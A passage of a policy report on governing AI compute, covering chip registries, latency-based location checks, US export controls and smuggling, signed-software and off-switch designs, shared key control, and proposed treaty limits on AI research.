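| Data centres | Many owners, from cloud companies to universities | Location, owner, repairs, resale and destruction |

A chip can only have a lasting identity once someone has tested it and found it works. Before that, inspectors would have to compare quantities, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 chips the size of an H100. If it understates the share of working chips by one percentage point, 6,000 chips go unrecorded. At half their peak speed, 6,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two days.

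The memory suppliers provide a check on this. An H100 carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so anyone finishing the missing chips would need 30,000 stacks from one of three companies. People at the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging plant would all have to falsify their records consistently to hide the theft. Inspectors could make this harder by stationing staff at the testing and packaging lines.

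Later transfers are harder to track. A server may pass through a distributor, a leasing company and a second-hand dealer, and the record could go wrong at each transfer. The registry would therefore need a rule that the last registered owner remains responsible for a chip until someone else accepts it. Owners would also have to hand in broken chips, since otherwise they could easily hide a working chip by claiming it had failed and been thrown away.

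Foundries already do part of this reporting. Under the foundry rule, they send the Bureau a quarterly report listing the product names and quantities of the chips they make for authorised designers. The reports don't cover designers with full approval, such as Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. That exemption makes sense in a rule meant to catch front companies for Chinese buyers, but a worldwide registry would need to cover the big designers' chips most of all.

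If production monitoring works, it should keep working even when the limit on cluster size falls, because inspectors track each chip separately, regardless of how many would make a dangerous cluster. As a last resort, governments could stop production at the few factories involved. *How to Catch a GPU* describes secret factories for leading AI chips as infeasible today because such factories are so large and complex. Secret factories would become more of a concern if much simpler chips were enough to break the rules.

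### Finding chips that people already own

A registry that started tomorrow would miss the chips that companies have already sold, though an outsider can trace the owners of many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (counting chips, not H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

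Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal which buildings they are in. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking for large sites and had no legal powers. Governments could order Nvidia and other sellers to hand over their sales records, then require each buyer to declare where its chips are now or to whom it resold them. Cloud companies also keep billing and hardware records that list the chips they rent out. Ansari rates these records as ready to use today but notes that they don't cover machines a company runs for itself.

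These methods could plausibly find most of the stock quickly, because a few large companies own much of it and have little reason to hide it. The AI Futures Project hopes to find 98.5%, but Epoch AI has traced only 78% to an owner. The difference would have to come from smaller buyers, resellers and governments, including some that bought through intermediaries to stay anonymous. An amnesty or a generous buy-back would help with owners who only fear a fine, but it would not persuade a state that wants a secret reserve. Finding that state's chips would require searching for hidden data centres.

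### How location checks work

Once a chip is in the registry, an authority needs some way to check that it hasn't moved. An inspector can visit and read serial numbers. A cheaper method uses the speed of light:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
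4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance.

For instance, a chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, and is probably much closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at two thirds of the speed of light. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur could easily meet that limit. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to respond by any route.

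An owner can make a chip seem farther from a landmark by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. The test is also too coarse to tell which side of a land border a chip is on, and it would need many landmarks to work well in places such as northern Vietnam.

The test fails if somebody extracts the secret key, because a cheap device near the landmark could then respond in the chip's place while the chip is used elsewhere. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so the authority has to decide how long to wait before sending an inspector. Chips that stop working without regular permission would solve this problem, but would require much more control over the hardware.

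The American debate has been about whether such checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

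At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt its location-tracking software. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026), reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. This largely answers the claim that tracking is infeasible even when customers cooperate, but it is little evidence that tracking would work against a government with physical possession of the chips and years to attack them.

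#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By 4 December, congressional leaders and the responsible committee chairs had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. That made the Act likely to become law, though Congress had not yet held the final votes.

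The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the tracking method. The Department could require location signals from the chip, or just "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which gives the Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements. Both criticisms seem fair, though the Department could choose stricter methods and act sooner.

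The larger gap for a worldwide regime is that the Act applies only to chips sent abroad. It would create no record of the chips in American data centres, and the Chinese government would presumably want to see such a record before restricting its own companies.

### How well existing export controls work

Export controls have made advanced chips harder for Chinese companies to get, but some chips still reach them. The Bureau itself wrote in January 2025 that the controls had "not entirely prevented" diversion and that smugglers kept using shell companies and intermediaries. In November 2025 US prosecutors brought charges over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of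 dollars, though the charges in both cases are accusations rather than convictions.

The total number of smuggled chips is unknown. A US senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That comes to at least $800 million, or about 27,000 chips at $30,000 each. The number could be lower, because smuggled chips may cost more than that and some of the money would have paid for servers. Even 9,000 chips would be far more than a secret project needs to exceed MIRI's training limit.

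A country trying to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate losing tens of thousands of chips out of millions, but a regime that has to prevent a single forbidden training run might not be able to. Judging such a regime by current controls is somewhat unfair, because current controls have no registry and, as Ansari points out, no way to check where a chip goes after its sale. Smugglers also exploit uncontrolled countries, where anyone can buy chips legally and resell them. If every country required a licence, smugglers would need to steal chips or bribe an inspector.

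#### Selling to China under conditions

In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on exporting certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. It limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers' identities, so that forbidden organisations can't use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product to confirm its performance.

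Independent testing would be valuable in any licensing regime because it replaces a chip designer's statement with a measurement. It also gives an outside party access to each shipment, which that party could then record in a registry. Checks on customers are weaker because the company doing them profits from the sale.

Within one year, Washington loosened its policy on chip exports to China and then began to tighten it again. Within days of the first change, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences above one level of chip performance and prohibit exports to countries of concern above a higher one, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. By November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China. By early December, the defence bill was set to include a ban of at least 18 months on selling China any chip as advanced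 as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

#### Renting in place of buying

A Chinese company can also use chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country. The November 2026 rule therefore requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything.

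This rule licenses the use of chips as well as their sale, so it comes closer to what the proposed treaties need, but it is much looser. A company that rented 750 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days, while MIRI would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work, but a customer could rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected providers. Ansari sees this as the main difficulty with customer checks, which are simple for one cloud company but hard to coordinate among many.

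The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia has said separately that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These measures are starting to produce some of the records an international registry would need, but no single body collects them.

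### Chips made in China

Controls at ASML, TSMC and the memory makers give other governments little leverage over a country that does not need those companies. China still partly depends on them. Its largest foundry, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. SMIC instead makes processors for Huawei with older machines, which have to print the finest patterns in several passes. This is slower than using EUV and tends to spoil more chips.

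China's factories still depend on foreign equipment and repairs. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. The Match Act, which congressional leaders have also attached to the defence bill, would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned this servicing.

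These pressures can slow Chinese production, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its own tools. Ansari expects a few companies to control the supply chain for only a limited time, and warns that this may be no longer than it takes to develop the most useful monitoring hardware. Export controls may therefore gain time but make a later treaty harder to enforce from outside.

A registry that covered only TSMC's customers would miss all of SMIC's output. Closing that gap would require China to let inspectors count wafers in its foundries, which it would be unlikely to do unless they also counted wafers in Taiwan and Arizona.

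## How would a signed-software requirement work?

A registry records where a chip is but not what it is doing. A signed-software requirement would fill that gap by letting a chip run a program only after checking that an authority has approved it. The H100 already checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, each time it starts, but it then runs any program its owner writes. The proposals would extend the check to those programs.

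### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature uses two linked numbers. The signer keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

To sign a program, the authority runs it through a formula that reduces it to a short number called a hash, then signs the hash. Changing one character of the program changes the hash, and in practice nobody can create a second program with the same hash.

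A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair (3, 33), the private key is 7 and the program's hash is 4.

1. The authority raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384. It divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature.
2. The chip raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096. It divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4.
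3. The chip works out the hash of the program it has received. If that is also 4, the program runs.

If someone alters the program and its hash changes to 5, the check fails. An attacker could find the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no known method can factor in a practical time on today's computers.

The owner must not be able to replace the public key in the chip, because they could then sign any software themselves. Manufacturers therefore build the key, or its hash, into the silicon. At start-up, in a process called secure boot, a small permanent program uses the key to check the next piece of software, which checks the next, until the whole system is running.

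A program with a security flaw keeps its valid signature even after the authority fixes the flaw in a newer version, so the chip needs another way to reject old software. It stores a minimum version number that can only go up. Once the minimum rises from 7 to 8, the chip will not load version 7 again.

Attestation lets an inspector confirm remotely what software a chip is running. As in a location check, the inspector sends a random number, but here the chip uses its own private key to sign the number together with hashes of its software. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. If the hashes match those of approved software, the inspector knows what is running. Attestation only provides information, so an owner could still run forbidden software and refuse to report, whereas a signature check stops the software from running at all.

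### From submission to execution

Suppose a Danish university wants to train a flood-forecasting model on 64 H100s, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That would take about nine days at half the chips' peak speed, and it falls in the band where MIRI's draft agreement requires approval. No country has such a procedure, but it might go like this:

1. The university sends the authority its source code, its FLOP estimate, a description of the training data and the chips' serial numbers.
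2. Reviewers read the code and run it briefly on a few chips to check the estimate.
3. The authority itself converts the source code into the form that chips run. Otherwise the university could show reviewers one program and get a signature for another.
4. The authority signs a licence containing the program's hash, the 64 serial numbers, a maximum FLOP and an expiry date.
5. Each chip checks the signature on the licence, then compares the hash with the program and the serial number with its own. If everything matches, training starts.
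6. The chips count their operations and stop when they reach the limit or the expiry date.
7. The chips sign a final report of how much computing they did.

If a researcher corrects one line of a licensed program, its hash changes and the licence no longer covers it. A team of 50 programmers who each made ten changes a day would send the authority 500 requests daily. A workable scheme would have to sign small jobs automatically and keep human review for large ones.

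Some programs also run other programs. An approved web browser on an iPhone runs scripts from any website, though Apple has not reviewed them. PyTorch, the toolkit most AI researchers use, likewise runs whatever code a researcher writes. If the authority signed PyTorch alone, the requirement would restrict almost nothing. The authority would have to sign the researcher's code together with PyTorch, or build limits into PyTorch itself.

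### Approved lists, meters, connection limits and off-switches

The Danish licence combines several controls that designers usually propose separately. One of them, an approved list, permits only programs that the authority has signed. It is the only control that depends on what the work is, so it requires the most review and the most disclosure by owners.

A metered licence permits a set amount of computing, whatever program is run. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* describes a version in which the user must ask again each time the allowance runs out, and the authority can turn a model off by not renewing. Small allowances give close control. A licence for 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP would last an H100 running at half speed about a day. But a thousand H100s on such licences would together pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so the authority would have to add up the licences and know which chips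 were working together. Even then, it could not tell from the total whether the owner had trained one forbidden model, trained hundreds of small ones or answered customers' questions with an old one.

Connection limits restrict which chips can work together by giving each chip a list of others with which it may exchange data at full speed. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could both show how large a cluster is and enforce a maximum size. One proposal that Ansari reviews would hold communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, sending one terabyte of model weights takes about 17 minutes, compared with about a second over an H100's fastest links.

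Seventeen minutes is far too long if chips have to share results after every step, but tolerable if they share every few hours. Researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication, and start-ups have already used some of them to train models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent the largest training runs without affecting legitimate scientific computing, according to Ansari, so a legislator would have to guess what limit to set.

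An off-switch stops a chip from working when its authorisation lapses. The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling some simple but necessary piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data. Every block works independently:

- It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers up.
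- It generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
- The issuer signs a licence for that number only, so nobody can use the licence twice.
- The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
- Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its piece of circuitry.

The chip stops working by default because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. Anyone who wants to use the chip without a licence has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry beside them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

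Petrie aims to stop anyone, mainly a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, from using more than 10,000 chips without authorisation. That target is sensible for combating smuggling but too lenient for MIRI's limits, since 1,000 H100s would be enough for a forbidden training run. His off-switch also doesn't restrict what a licensed chip runs, so the owner of a licensed cluster could train anything until the allowance ran out.

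### What exists so far

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was an early plan for combining these pieces. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the law required one, it had a current licence. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for newly found security flaws to keep using their chips.

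Much of this resembles features already in use. Google checks remotely that nobody has tampered with chips in its data centres, and some online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years. More than two years later, Ansari still found large differences in readiness:

| Part | State in April 2026 |
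|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation | On sale in the H100, though its protected mode did not yet cover jobs that use many chips |
| Counters for operations and data traffic | On sale in the H100, but meant for finding faults, and firmware can reach them |
| Metering that resists tampering | Designs without a working prototype |
| Off-switches inside the chip | A detailed design without a working prototype |
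| Connection limits inside the chip | Speculative |
| Approval by several governments | Speculative, with no prototype |

Nvidia's location-tracking software shows that a manufacturer can add some monitoring to chips without new hardware, but this monitoring falls far short of controlling what the chips run.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from Petrie and colleagues. A second processor sits in the same sealed casing as the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. It could count FLOP, record hashes of the training data, enforce licences and accept new rules after the chip has left the factory. If someone breaks the casing, it erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but say that high physical security could take several years. Ansari points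 out that one processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much checking all the traffic would slow the chip.

Deploying the new hardware would add to the delay. Ansari cites an estimate of four more years before enough of the world's chips would have it. If work began in early 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, governments would depend on firmware updates to existing chips, which are quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

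How strong the protection must be depends on who owns the chip. Commercial security features mostly protect an owner against outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with a laboratory and years to work on the chip. Intel's SGX, which is supposed to keep programs secret even from a computer's owner, has had a series of serious flaws. CNAS distinguishes tamper-proof hardware, which withstands an attack, from tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that one took place. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve and may be enough for chips in declared data centres that inspectors visit, but a stolen chip that inspectors will not see again needs tamper-proof hardware.

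### The $1,000 proposal

Some supporters of a long halt argued in online discussions in 2026 that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only signed code. They don't think this would be very invasive, because Apple's phones and nearly all game consoles already run only signed software, and most of their owners don't mind. Ordinary processors would stay unrestricted, and only a few chipmakers would have to comply. Supporters also see the rule as a way to avoid monitoring far more people, which governments would have to do if better methods eventually made ordinary computers dangerous.

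Signed software on phones is a weaker precedent for AI chips than it looks. Android requires every app to carry a signature but accepts the developer's own, which shows only that an update comes from the same developer as the original. Apple does review apps, but no law requires it to, and anyone who dislikes its rules can buy another phone or a computer. A legal requirement covering all powerful AI chips would leave researchers no unrestricted alternative. Universities also buy chips such as the H100 to run newly written code, whereas hardly anyone buys a PlayStation to write software for it.

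Game consoles are a closer comparison, since the manufacturer approves each game. Hackers have attacked them for decades, with mixed results. In 2010 hackers showed they could calculate the private key used to sign PlayStation 3 software, because Sony had made a mistake when generating its signatures. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of Nintendo's Switch, which used an Nvidia chip. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold. Most owners never took advantage of either flaw, so the manufacturers' business survived. Similar flaws would do much more damage to a regime that could not tolerate even one forbidden training run.

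The price limit also has problems. In 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 gaming card at $999. A rough calculation from its published speeds gives it nearly a quarter of an H100's TPP, the performance score used in US export rules. A hundred of these cards would cost about $100,000 and count as about 23 H100-equivalents, above MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster. None of them would need signed code, although their small memory and slow links would make the cluster poor for training large models. Chips would also drop out of the rule as they got cheaper. A limit on performance and memory would avoid this, and could be set so that the cheapest chip it covers costs about $1,000 today.

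The rule would also cover gaming cards above the limit, such as the RTX 4090. PC games send the card small graphics programs, which the card's driver software converts into machine instructions on the player's computer. Nobody could sign all of this code in advance. Nvidia could sign the driver, but then the driver would have to detect forbidden work.

#### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia once tried something similar. In February 2021, during a shortage, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The limiter detected the characteristic pattern of Ethereum's mining algorithm. A month later, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit on some cards. By May 2022, mining software had restored full speed on most of the models affected. Nvidia dropped the limiter later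 that year, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

Gamers noticed almost nothing, which supports the claim that a restriction on one kind of work can leave other customers alone. But people who wanted to make money from mining defeated the limiter in only about 15 months, and AI training would be harder to limit than mining. Ethereum miners all had to run the same algorithm because the network would reject anything else, whereas an AI developer can rearrange a training program in countless ways and still get a useful model. This is a reason to prefer a list of permitted programs to a list of forbidden ones, since a chip with a permitted list would refuse any program its designers hadn't thought of, while the limiter would have let an overlooked way of mining run at full speed.

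Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* mentions a different approach that Plan A holds in reserve for consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments might have chipmakers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. People would keep their existing laptops. Some owners object, on grounds of liberty, to any hardware that restricts what they can do with it.

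### Telling harmless work from dangerous work

Training a neural network, running a chatbot and predicting the shape of a protein all consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Many engineering simulations use the same operations, so a chip can't identify a program's purpose from the arithmetic alone.

Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and no one has systematically tested the method against people who disguise their work.

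Even 95% accuracy would cause trouble if forbidden jobs were rare. Suppose a cloud company runs a million jobs, of which 100 break the rules, and the software classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. It would flag 95 of the forbidden jobs and about 50,000 lawful ones, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Checking only the largest jobs would help a great deal, because there are so few of them. But this example assumes the software can tell forbidden jobs from lawful ones. The real software has the easier task of recognising AI training in general, and it would classify both the flood model and a forbidden model as training.

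Some critics of chip controls conclude that no mechanism can pick out only the dangerous uses and leave everyone else's privacy and freedom intact. They argue that uranium is different because inspectors can control it at the power station without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity, whereas AI chips are themselves the general-purpose technology.

The critics seem to be right about current technology. Ansari cites an assessment that detailed checks on whether a job obeyed the rules are not yet possible unless someone looks at the code or the data. A protected mode like the H100's might one day let a developer prove compliance without revealing either.

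But approved lists and meters don't try to meet the critics' standard. With an approved list, people read the code before it runs, so the chip doesn't have to recognise anything, but the owner has to show the reviewers the code. With a meter, nobody needs to see the code, but a large climate simulation may need the same permission as a large language model. The argument is therefore about whether these drawbacks are acceptable, and how serious they are depends heavily on how many chips the rule covers. According to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. If the limits had to be lowered far enough to cover laptops, the same procedures would affect almost everyone.

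#### What reviewers could go on

A reviewer with the source code can usually see whether a program trains a neural network, how large the network is and roughly how many FLOP the run will take. The reviewer can tell much less about what the finished system will be able to do, because much the same program could train a chatbot or a model that writes computer viruses, depending on the data. Data is harder to review than code because there is far more of it, and some training programs generate their own data as they run. So a reviewer can enforce rules about size and method fairly well but has to guess at capability.

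Developers could also mislead a reviewer by describing a language model as a weather model, or by dividing a forbidden run into pieces that each look harmless. The authority could respond by licensing the code, the data and the amount of computing together, and by checking whether a job starts from weights that an earlier job produced.

Checking training runs afterwards would also help. In a method called proof of learning, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, repeating ten of them would have about a 65% chance of revealing it, and repeating 30 would have about a 96% chance. These figures assume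 that the inspector always recognises a falsified interval, and designing protocols secure enough to guarantee that is still a research problem. Both sides would also need to trust the computer used for the repeat runs. The method checks only the training that the developer declared, so it would miss an undeclared run on other chips.

Petrie's design doesn't specify who would set the standard that reviewers apply, though he mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities. A domestic regulator could sign routine work quickly, but it would have reasons to favor its own country's companies. An international body would be more even-handed, but every developer would have to show it trade secrets. Either would need reviewers who understand the latest training methods, and most of them work for the companies that would be applying for approval.

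The most practical system would approve small jobs automatically, meter medium ones and have people review the largest. This would limit reviewers to perhaps thousands of cases a year, but it would let small experiments with better algorithms through. If governments want to stop those as well, the signing authority would have to judge research ideas, and code would be poor evidence for that.

### Who holds the keys

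Whoever holds the private keys decides what the chips may do. If the manufacturer holds them, a government can order it to approve or refuse software. If the United States alone held them, it could shut down every covered chip in the world, which few other governments would accept. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches.

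Shared control is simple in principle. A chip could contain an American and a Chinese public key and require a valid signature from each. With seven members, for example, it could require signatures from any five. Ansari compares such schemes to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, but notes that nobody has settled what should happen when one party doesn't answer.

What happens when a signature is missing matters more than the cryptography. If a chip needs both signatures to keep working, the United States or China can stop the other's data centres by withholding its signature. If it needs both signatures to stop, either country can break the agreement and keep its own chips running. Requiring both signatures only for new programs is less drastic, because a quarrel would stop new training but leave hospitals and banks with the software they already use.

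Longer licences also reduce the harm from a quarrel or a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with a back-up delivery method, if necessary a storage device carried by hand. A government that expelled its inspectors would have only days of lawful computing left before it had to break the locks. But with three-month licences, it could finish most of the runs that MIRI's draft forbids before the first licence expired.

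Anyone who stole a complete set of private keys could also approve any program on any chip that accepted them. This happened on a small scale in 2022, when hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. If several parties share control of the keys, a thief has to rob more than one of them. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock them all, and keep copies in several places, because the chips would stop for good if every copy were lost.

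A key built into the silicon at the factory is very hard for an owner to replace, but the authority can't replace it after a theft either. Designers could include spare keys and a way to retire old ones. The signature method itself might also fail, for example if someone built a large enough quantum computer, so Petrie recommends mixing blocks that use different methods, including some that use no cryptography.

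Finally, each country would need to know that the hardware matches the published design. China might suspect that chips designed in the United States secretly accept another key, and Americans might suspect that some chips made in China skip the check. Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design under a microscope. If 1% of a factory's chips had an alteration that the examiners could recognise, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The examiners would need to choose the sample themselves, both in Taiwan and at SMIC. At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million.

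## Can research itself be banned?

Signed software limits what people can run on powerful chips, but researchers can discover a better training method on a few chips that no authority watches. The MIRI agreement and the related draft treaty on the book's website therefore restrict research directly. A government could pass such a law, and it would probably stop most of the work, since most researchers want to work legally and publish. The government would find it much harder to define the forbidden work clearly or to find a small team that carried on in secret.

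### What the drafts forbid

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They want to restrict it anyway because better training methods would weaken a limit on chips. Researchers might also develop a different approach to AI that needs far less computing than today's neural networks. Limits on FLOP would give little protection against that.

Article VIII of their agreement lists four kinds of restricted research:

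- Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed.
- Methods that would let people develop superintelligence across many unmonitored sites, or that are meant to get around the FLOP limits.
- Advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

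Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence. The book's version of *Article VIII* has no such exemption. It also restricts all training methods designed for consumer hardware, whatever people use them to train.

Both drafts forbid publishing, teaching and funding banned research. They also forbid hosting and supervising it, so that companies can't divide a project among countries. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop the work within their borders.

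The restrictions on chip research are meant instead to stop data centres from becoming easier to hide, since more efficient chips do the same work with less electricity. However, factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone chips, so a ban on improving those processes would also hold back phones and laptops. Neither draft explains how to separate research on AI chips from research on other chips.

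### Three test cases

If a hospital uses existing methods to train a model to find tumours in scans, neither draft restricts the research, though a training run above 10^22 FLOP would still need approval. A hospital that invents a new method is the harder case. In 2015, researchers at the University of Freiburg designed a neural network called U-Net to pick out cells in microscope images. Developers later used the same design in general image generators, including Stable Diffusion, a use that a reviewer in 2015 would have had little reason to expect.

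The second case is a faster optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). One that cut the compute for training leading models by 10% would fall under the book's draft, which covers any efficiency gain. It would probably be legal under the MIRI agreement, because 10% isn't dramatic. But eleven such improvements would together cut the compute by more than two thirds, about as much as a year of progress at the historical rate. Officials would have to decide whether to judge each improvement alone or add them up. The exemption for applications doesn't help them, because the same optimiser could train either the tumour model or a leading chatbot.

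Finally, suppose a mathematician proves how many examples a neural network needs to learn a certain kind of pattern. A proof isn't a training method, so it probably falls outside both drafts. Yet it might show engineers where current methods waste data, and it might take years for anyone to notice this. Officials could control and review all such theory, but they would have to read a great deal of harmless mathematics. A broad ban on learning theory would also obstruct alignment research, which needs to explain what models learn and why.

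On a plain reading, the two drafts would treat variations on these cases as follows:

| Research | MIRI agreement | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour model, existing methods | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tumour model, new training method for desktop computers | Probably allowed | Restricted |
| Optimiser that cuts training compute by 10% | Probably allowed | Restricted |
| Optimiser that cuts it by 90% | Restricted | Restricted |
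| Theorem about neural networks | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Theorem about an approach other than machine learning | Allowed unless it materially advances towards superintelligence | Restricted |

Officials would have to predict what a discovery will lead to under the narrower MIRI wording, but mostly not under the book's. Under either draft, an international office called the Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and could revise the categories. Scher and colleagues also propose that each country set up a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

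### How little hardware a discovery needs

If new methods always required huge experiments, inspectors could find forbidden research by watching large clusters. To test whether new methods do require them, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of the time. All concern pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Where the original paper for an innovation gave enough detail, he calculated the total FLOP used in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

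A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit on total FLOP equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers who invented the transformer used a machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about a day.

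Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check that they worked. But the inventors sometimes needed many chips at once. One method for dividing a large model among chips was tested on hardware equal to about 50 H100s, though only briefly.

MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A team could legally own eight, which cost around $250,000, and do forbidden research on them without being inspected. Lowering the limit would not solve this, because someone would still have to find the illegal clusters. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

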